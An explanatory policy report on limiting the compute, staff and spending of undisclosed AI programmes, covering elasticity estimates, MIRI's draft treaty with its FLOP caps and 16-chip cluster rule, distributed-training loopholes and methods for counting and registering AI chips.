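# Limits on compute, staff and spending for undisclosed AI programmes

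## Inputs, activities and the two kinds of undisclosed programme

An input-based limit on AI development is a ceiling, set by a law or an international agreement, on the chips, staff or money that a programme may have. Most of the interest in such limits concerns frontier AI, the few most capable systems, and arises because outsiders can see a large data centre far more easily than they can see what its owners do inside it. Frontier development needs very large numbers of specialised chips, skilled people and a great deal of money, so a government that cannot watch the work might restrict these resources instead. Whether that would succeed depends on how well anyone can count each resource and how much a shortage of it slows the work.

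An undisclosed programme is an AI development effort whose existence, size or content its owners keep secret from outsiders. Much of this secrecy is lawful. Armed forces run classified projects, and companies use unreleased models in-house. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes this in-house use as a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. A covert programme is an undisclosed programme that breaks an agreement or a law.

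### Keeping a lawful programme small, and starving a covert one

When the secret programme is lawful, the authorities know that it exists, even if they do not know what it is working on. A rule sets the cap as a figure, and the owner can report its use of resources against that figure. A treaty might, for example, let each side keep a classified laboratory so long as it stays too small to approach the frontier. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 research agenda from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2040*, lists a related idea called "CERN for AI", in which one international project develops frontier AI while regulation keeps every other project well behind it. A ceiling on inputs is one obvious way to keep them behind. The risk is that the ceiling is set too high, or that methods improve until the permitted resources are enough for something dangerous.

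A covert programme does not report what it uses, so governments can only try to limit it by controlling the supply of what it needs and noticing what goes missing. For chips, this means separating declared compute, which owners have reported to the body that verifies the agreement, from undeclared compute, which they have not. It also means keeping a chain of custody, a record that follows each chip from factory to data centre so that missing chips can be detected. The effective limit on a covert programme is then whatever it can gather before anyone notices. Suppose a treaty allows a lawful secret laboratory 1,000 chips, but the inspectors' count could be wrong by 100,000. A party that cheats could then gather up to 100,000 chips undetected, and lowering the treaty's limit would restrict only the parties that comply.

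### Limits on inputs and limits on activities

A cap on the number of chips that a company or country may own is a pure input limit, and an inspector needs only a count to enforce it. The AI Futures Project mentions a version for states, "GPU arms control", under which countries would limit their stock of AI chips or the flow of new ones, as past treaties reduced stocks of weapons. An activity-based limit restricts what a programme may do, such as by banning a kind of training or a line of research. Enforcing it requires some knowledge of the work itself. Inspecting the work reveals more than counting the equipment, which matters to states with secrets to keep.

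Several of the best-known proposals mix inputs and activities. Compute, an input, is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. A rule that no single run may exceed, say, 10^25 FLOP therefore limits an activity, training, by the amount of compute it uses.

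A rough calculation shows how the rule differs from a chip cap. Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. An owner of 1,000 such chips needs about 230 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. An owner of 10,000 needs 23 days, and could complete fifteen such runs in a year without breaking the rule. A cap of 1,000 chips would stop the larger owner, but it would let the smaller one continue a single run for five years and reach nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

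*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, combines FLOP thresholds on training with restrictions on dangerous research, and relies on chip tracking to verify the thresholds. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network and a rate limit on inference (running a model after training). The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a ban on compute-intensive AI research that governments could enforce through declarations of compute and physical inspections, without access to anyone's algorithms. This ban restricts an activity, though most of the evidence for enforcing it concerns an input, compute.

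A rule may forbid one thing while an inspector measures another. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a scientific advisory board, lists both the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. The amount is evidence about an input, and the allocation is evidence about an activity. An input can also be measured without being limited. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that annual spending on AI research or compute could decide which companies fall under frontier regulation, which would give those companies duties without capping their spending.

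The choice between limiting inputs and limiting activities matters most if an agreement fails. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the parties let the stock of chips grow but restrict what developers may do with them. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that compute and published but prohibited techniques would both accumulate, and a defector could use them almost immediately. He thinks one secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, which rests on contested assumptions about how fast software can improve itself. Even without those assumptions, an owner can quickly repurpose an existing data centre but cannot use chips that were never made. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that limiting compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. However, a chip cap also prevents ordinary uses of those chips, which an activity rule would allow.

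### What each input contributes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's capability depends on training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Developers improve algorithmic efficiency through research, which requires people, compute for experiments and, increasingly, compute to run AI agents that do some of the work.

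Compute is an input to at least two activities, experiments and the final training run. FLOP caps address the final run, which may use the smaller share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went on experiments and on training that never fed directly into a public product. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies. If these ratios are typical, a programme could respect a cap on its largest run and still use most of its compute to find better methods. A cap on the number of chips a programme owns would also limit its experiments.

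Researchers decide which experiments to run, write the code and interpret the results. They can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas at small scale first. Money contributes indirectly, by buying chips and paying salaries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

Algorithms are hard to monitor because they are information. Researchers can copy a method at no cost and carry it in memory, so inspectors cannot count how many a country has. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap on compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, from about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to tenfold a year for the whole development process. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time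 Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5-fold. If efficiency triples every year, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP could after three years achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute when the cap was set.

That probably overstates the gain for a small programme. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, find that pretraining methods have improved by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to nearly sixteenfold and a little over threefold. Many of the new methods help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute becomes the limit, and capability stalls until the developer adds chips. In that case, a developer under a tight compute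 cap could have every published technique and gain little from most of them.

### A production function for research

How much a shortage of compute slows research depends on whether something else can take its place. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice for this problem has a constant elasticity of substitution:

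F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research effort. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

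In this example, a programme has 1% of a rival's compute and an equal staff. The rival's compute, staff and research effort are all set to 1, and compute and staff each have a weight of one half.

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and F = 1/(0.5/0.01 + 0.5/1) = 1/50.5. The programme moves at about 2% of the rival's speed.
- If σ = 1, F is the square root of 0.01, which is 10%.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and F = (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1)² = 0.55², about 30%.

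The same formula covers a milder cap, and a programme that tries to make up for its missing chips by hiring.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10% of rival's compute, equal staff | 1% of compute, equal staff | 1% of compute, ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| 2 | 43% | 30% | 266% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, hiring more researchers would barely help and could never lift the programme above 2%. With an elasticity of 2, a programme with ten times the staff would overtake a rival that has a hundred times its chips. A cap on compute alone would then do little to constrain a state willing to assign enough people, so the cap would have to cover staff as well. Because compute and staff have equal weights, a programme with full compute and 1% of the staff gets the same three results as one with full staff and 1% of the compute.

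The weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They hardly matter at an elasticity of 0.5, where raising the weight on compute from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the speed of the 1% programme from 3.3% to 1.4%. At an elasticity of 2, the same change lowers it from 53% to 14%.

The speed figures also assume that both programmes start with equally good algorithms and that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. The gain may be smaller, since parallel teams duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent λ on research effort, which is below 1 when duplication occurs. Duplication favours a small programme because it wastes less effort. If λ were 0.5, the speeds of 2%, 10% and 30% would become 14%, 32% and 55%.

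The effect of a cap on total spending, unlike that of a cap on either input, does not depend on the elasticity. The formula has constant returns to scale, so a programme with 1% of a rival's budget gets 1% of the research effort if it pays the same prices and can choose its own mix of chips and people. In theory, this makes a spending cap the most predictable of the three. However, a state can pay its engineers below the market wage or use chips it already owns, in which case the budget understates the research effort.

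### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress without any new chips, which also depends on σ. One side of that debate holds that more or better thinking can replace compute, because good researchers pick the right experiments and run them small. The other holds that every idea eventually needs a large and expensive test, so extra thinking only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

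Whitfill and Wu use price changes to infer how easily AI firms can substitute compute for researchers. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a firm can make this substitution, the more its compute per employee should have risen in response. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and regressed compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices.

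Their baseline specification uses raw compute as the input, which assumes that a given quantity of compute contributes as much to research at a firm with giant models as at a firm with small ones. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which indicates strong substitution. At that elasticity, the programme with 1% of the compute in the worked example above would run at about 35% of its rival's speed.

Their alternative specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a firm can run near the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. It assumes that testing an idea requires larger experiments as the models that will use it grow. Models grew faster than compute prices fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10.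 The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the two inputs are perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. In that case, a programme with 1% of its rival's compute, working on models of the rival's size, would run at about 1% of the rival's speed.

The programme could also train models a hundredth of the size. Its ratio of research to training compute would then match the rival's, and on this specification its algorithms would improve just as quickly, though on small models. The value of these improvements depends on how well methods carry over from one scale to another, and Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that many carry over badly.

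Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The baseline has better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, and it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero.

The data cannot settle the question, mainly because nobody outside the firms knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is very different, at nine parts experiments to one part final training, although the two may draw the line between research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not distort the results, because the regression absorbs it, but a drift in the ratio over the decade would. The alternative specification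 is affected most, because it is meant to capture the effect of the number of near-frontier experiments, and a fixed ratio means that this number never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards, with an error margin that easily includes 1, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar in every case, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make the inputs complements and cut the 35% in the worked example to 7%.

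No better measurement appeared in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of training runs, the point on which the two specifications differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model bottlenecks in experimental compute.

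The nearest thing to a new figure is the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would cause a sixfold slowdown, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. With equal weights and an unchanged staff, the formula gives a slowdown of 5.5 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.2 times at an elasticity of 1, so the guess suggests that compute and labour are complements. The comparison is loose because the forecasters have in mind a period in which AI agents do much of the research. Agents run on chips, so cutting compute would also cut labour. The forecasters attribute most of their uncertainty to the current rate of software progress.

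Cunningham and colleagues suggest how developers could measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. The best test would give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute, which is expensive. A less expensive option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would show whether the two inputs are near-perfect complements, since doubling one alone would then gain almost nothing, but intermediate cases would be hard to tell apart. With equal weights, doubling one input raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. Yet the programme with 1% of its rival's compute would move at 2% of the rival's speed at the lower elasticity and 30% at the higher one.

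## A draft treaty that caps training runs and registers chips

Governments that wanted to restrict AI development today would have to set numerical limits without knowing how easily researchers can make up for having fewer chips. The most detailed attempt to set such limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The draft treaty is meant to postpone, possibly for decades, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

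### The limits on training

The draft treaty lets anyone train a model below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run before it starts and give supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site, approve the run in writing and check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, though the treaty's technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine.

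By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them openly, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The draft lets people keep using these models but caps any further training of them at 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could start from a model well above the main cap and keep improving it.

The main cap is slightly below the scale of strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

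### The sixteen-chip rule

Inspectors can enforce a cap on training only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, the owner of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must register it and keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have very fast connections to each other, or work together on a job over a network. Countries have 120 days from the treaty's start to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues expect clusters this small to be hard to find.

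This rule allows an owner to keep at most 16 chips in any one undeclared cluster, but it does not limit how many chips anyone may own. A company with 100,000 chips can keep them all in a declared data centre and use them to run existing models. The rule therefore restricts the chips available to hidden programmes but not to declared ones. The draft also allows the United States and China to jointly limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

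The 16-chip limit and the 10^24 FLOP cap are meant to work together. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format that developers often use for training. If the chips run at 40% of that speed on average, sixteen of them perform in a year

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is a fifth of the cap, so an undeclared cluster would need five years to reach it. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use 8-bit arithmetic, in which H100s are about twice as fast, and achieve 50% of that higher speed. On these more favourable assumptions, sixteen H100s would reach the cap in two years and pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold in just over a week.

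The cap on further training of existing models is much easier to break. Sixteen undeclared chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks at the faster speed and in six months at the slower speed. To extend that to two years, the treaty would have to lower the cluster limit to fewer than two H100s. Scher and colleagues mention a limit of 8 as a possible revision and note that smaller limits are harder to enforce. The cluster rule therefore protects well against someone training a large model from scratch, but rather little against someone improving a model that is already public.

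### Who would enforce it

The United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, and both would have to agree on every decision. The technical body, under a director-general, would register chips and review training runs, but either country could veto its decisions.

Any member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, which in effect lets the United States and China block inspections of their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep gathering intelligence on each other, and the draft forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites or hide activities from them. It also requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

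The penalties range from extra monitoring and sanctions to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. They also apply to countries outside the treaty. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. These measures look much stronger against other countries than against the two that could most easily run a large covert programme.

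### The earlier compute-cap treaty

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists a 2023 proposed treaty by Miotti and Wasil among the proposals that preceded MIRI's draft. Like MIRI's draft, the 2023 treaty bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. It also requires governments to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP.

It is much stricter in one respect, because it would ban possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. The 50 to 100 models that MIRI's draft leaves in use would therefore become illegal. People have already downloaded many of these models, so a ban on possessing them would be close to unenforceable.

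The treaty is vaguer about hardware. Governments would themselves report large concentrations of advanced chips, but the treaty sets no threshold for "large" and leaves the inspection rules and the international agency to later negotiations. Unlike MIRI's draft, it places no restrictions on AI research. Instead, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, because Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time.

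### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP at the start will need 10^24/g^t FLOP after t years. The cap has to fall at that rate to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The limit on undeclared clusters has to fall just as fast, or an undeclared cluster of sixteen chips will reach the lower cap in less time.

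Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, from research published in 2024. Epoch AI has put it at 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Gundlach and colleagues found a rate of 1.5 for pretraining at small scale. Estimates run from 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached. Catch-up progress can be very fast because latecomers can copy known methods and train their models on the output of stronger ones.

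| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after 1 year (FLOP) | Cap after 3 years (FLOP) | Time until the 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 6.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 8 months |

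If the gain is 3 times a year, negotiators could probably lower the cap fast enough for a while. At 6 times, the cap would have to fall below the draft's current monitoring threshold within three years. At 50 times, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have to drop to 2 × 10^22 FLOP after one year and 8 × 10^18 after three, which a single H100 at 40% of its top speed can perform in about six hours.

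These rates come from years in which thousands of researchers worked openly and the supply of chips grew fast. A treaty that restricted both research and chips would presumably lower the rates, though nobody has measured by how much. The catch-up figures need particular care. Under MIRI's draft, the strongest existing models would stay in use, so a small programme could still learn from them. Once it had caught up, it would have no better model to learn from, and its progress should slow.

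Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery during the treaty would bring almost two years of ordinary progress at once, possibly without warning. This is one reason they would restrict research as well as compute. They also worry that if algorithms kept improving steadily, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. They add that entirely new approaches to AI would probably need far less compute than today's.

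In an emergency, the draft lets the director-general lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore prevent a lower cap from lasting beyond thirty days by withholding its consent.

### Training spread over many small sites

A covert programme might also try to train one large model across many clusters, each too small to need registering. The draft forbids this, since chips that work together count as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this kind of training keeps improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect large runs by physical means. It also discusses a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed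 computing and that governing it would require control over computing infrastructure in general.

Developers normally put all their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Newer methods reduce this traffic but make training somewhat less efficient. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how large a training run a developer could complete with these methods in two years, using ordinary internet connections and keeping every site within the 16-chip limit. The developer would need $1.6 million of hardware to exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million, and 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion.

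The larger runs provide less useful compute than their totals suggest. The totals already allow for the efficiency lost by spreading out the work, but not for the limited memory at small sites, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal and use far more compute on it than the model can use well. After Rahman corrects for this, the 10^25 run is worth about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in an ordinary data centre, and the 10^26 run only 2.1 × 10^25. The developer spends over 120 times as much on the larger run but gets only a little more than three times the useful compute. On these figures, a hidden network could break the treaty's cap cheaply but would have great difficulty getting near the frontier.

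The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic about the evader's performance, and some evidence suggests they were. Covenant-72B's developers, who trained the model over the internet, compressed the data passing between sites about nine times more than the simulator had assumed, with little loss of quality. Rahman updated the simulator accordingly.

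MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges the loophole and proposes that the treaty limit an unregistered cluster's memory as well as its computing power. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the equivalent of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that a secret frontier-scale run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

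MIRI also describes three ways inspectors might uncover such a network. When the treaty starts, governments would track down most existing chips, which would leave few for a secret programme to collect. A frontier-scale network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them might report it. Challenge inspections could also find evidence at one site that leads to the rest.

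These arguments are persuasive for a very large network. Rahman's 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s, and a reasonably accurate chip count should reveal that so many are missing. The arguments are much weaker for a run just above the cap, which would need only a few sites and a few dozen chips. A national chip count is unlikely to be precise enough to reveal so small a gap, and a handful of trusted employees could run the whole operation. Inspections would also help less than MIRI suggests, because the draft limits them to 20 a year in each country and requires American and Chinese consent for each one.

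A small breach of this kind would matter less at first, because the draft set its cap below the level that Scher and colleagues expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. It would matter more each year as algorithms improved, and if they improved by a factor of 3 each year, that safety margin would not last long.

### When to relax the limits

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods work. Finke considers how an agreement could make such conditions a rule. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in the survey, which include the Washington Naval Treaty and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, specifies conditions for ending it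 entirely.

Finke argues that a condition for relaxing the limits should, in order of importance, reflect the real level of risk, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers could spend the time before it preparing for a rapid expansion. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might disagree with its judgment and would be reluctant to let it bind them. Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, sets the conditions for safe development.

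Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke recommends four months' notice, instead of MIRI's twelve, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that saw an outsider building one could then leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's longer period gives inspectors time to remove the departing country's chips and chipmaking equipment. With four months' notice, the country would probably keep more of both.

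A fixed cap also becomes less strict in effect as algorithms improve, because the same compute can train a more capable model. Members would have to agree to lower the cap to offset this, so if they could not agree on any change, the limits would still loosen.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of late 2026, no government appears to have limited the chips, staff or spending of its own AI developers, and none is publicly negotiating such limits. In laws that mention training compute, such as the European Union's AI Act, the amount used determines which models need safety tests. American export controls restrict the chips that some other countries can buy, but those countries have not agreed to the controls.

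*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments announced a dialogue in September that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that Beijing calls it an AI dialogue. The two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The cited passages don't mention a limit on compute or chips.

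The announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. A more radical appeal had come a year earlier. According to the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The statement leaves open whether governments should enforce the ban by limiting inputs.

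On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out Washington's expectations for the dialogue, ahead of a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A cap on training compute would restrict American companies far more than sharing testing and oversight methods would.

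Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route to their agreement that begins with joint declarations and secure communication between officials, and the talks resemble these opening steps. Before negotiating any caps, the two countries would also exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and on the location and capacity of their data centres. Neither the September statements nor Bessent's remarks commit either country to disclosing any of this information.

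## Counting chips, power and data centres

If the United States and China reported their data centres to each other, each would want to know whether the other had left anything out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task, in which the verifier must establish that no large undeclared cluster exists, either in its own building or inside a data centre that inspectors already know about. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even perfect inspections of declared chips would achieve little if it could easily hide others.

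A verifier can approach the problem as bookkeeping. For any one country,

undeclared chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips declared.

Each number on the right needs its own method, and an error in any of them produces an equal error in the result. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call a method cooperative if the inspected state has to take part. Most of the bookkeeping is cooperative in this sense. States can also use unilateral methods, such as satellite images and spying, which need nobody's permission and might find a hidden site directly.

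### Counting new chips at the factory

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories that make the most advanced AI chips below 20. (Scher was later the first author of MIRI's draft treaty.) *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists parts of the supply chain that are even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

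Companies' records from these steps can be checked against each other. A plant that packages 100,000 AI chips must have received enough processors and memory for that many, so a false figure from one company would conflict with its suppliers' records unless the suppliers lied too. Scher and Thiergart would also put inspectors and cameras in the factories, audit inventories and interview employees.

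Counting chips at the factory misses any that disappear after they leave. It could also miss a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten think chip factories are currently too large and complex to keep secret. If better algorithms made older and simpler chips good enough, a secret factory would become more practical, though it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. An agreement would also have to provide access to the factories that supply Chinese chip designers such as Huawei.

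The larger gap is the stock of chips made before anyone began counting. Epoch AI has tried to reconstruct it from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough effort would trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

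Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific buildings, although it looked only for the largest sites. A government with access to sales records and tax files could presumably locate a much larger share.

### Following each chip to its owner

The chain of custody starts at the factory, which records each chip's identity. Every later holder records when the chip arrived and who received it next, so the records will show if one firm has shipped a chip that no other firm has received. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

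The present market makes chips hard to trace. Customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers, most of them small firms scattered around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine how the United States could enforce its export controls and conclude that nobody could follow the full paper trail of every chip. They suggest tracing a random sample through licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. They consider even this a weak check, because companies can forge documents and conceal their owners. They expect it to work only against cheats of low or moderate sophistication, and a government is far more capable than that.

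If an international agreement banned most chip transfers outside monitored facilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume it would, inspectors would have few legal resales to follow.

### Registries and inspections

The chain of custody would supply the entries for a registry that lists every chip, its owner and its location. Owners would have to update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. American export rules set a limited precedent by requiring certain approved data centres abroad to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. States might accept a wider registry more readily than other forms of oversight. Baker and colleagues note that a list of data centres reveals much less than the models and code inside them, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

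Inspectors can check a registry without looking at every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors pick n serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 95% at about 300 chips. If only 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. If 16 were missing, the cluster limit in MIRI's draft, they would need to check well over 100,000. Sampling can therefore reveal the diversion of a large cluster with relatively few checks, but it cannot enforce a limit as low as 16 chips. It also cannot detect chips that the owner never declared, since they have no entry in the registry.

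Inspectors also need to confirm that the chips are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that equipment runs and check the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger but slower test is to switch on the chip and verify its identity cryptographically.

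Between visits, cameras can watch the racks, and jointly monitored gates can record what enters and leaves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Live video would also let inspectors tour a site remotely, but AI-generated video could replace the real feed. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote inspection as less effective than a visit.

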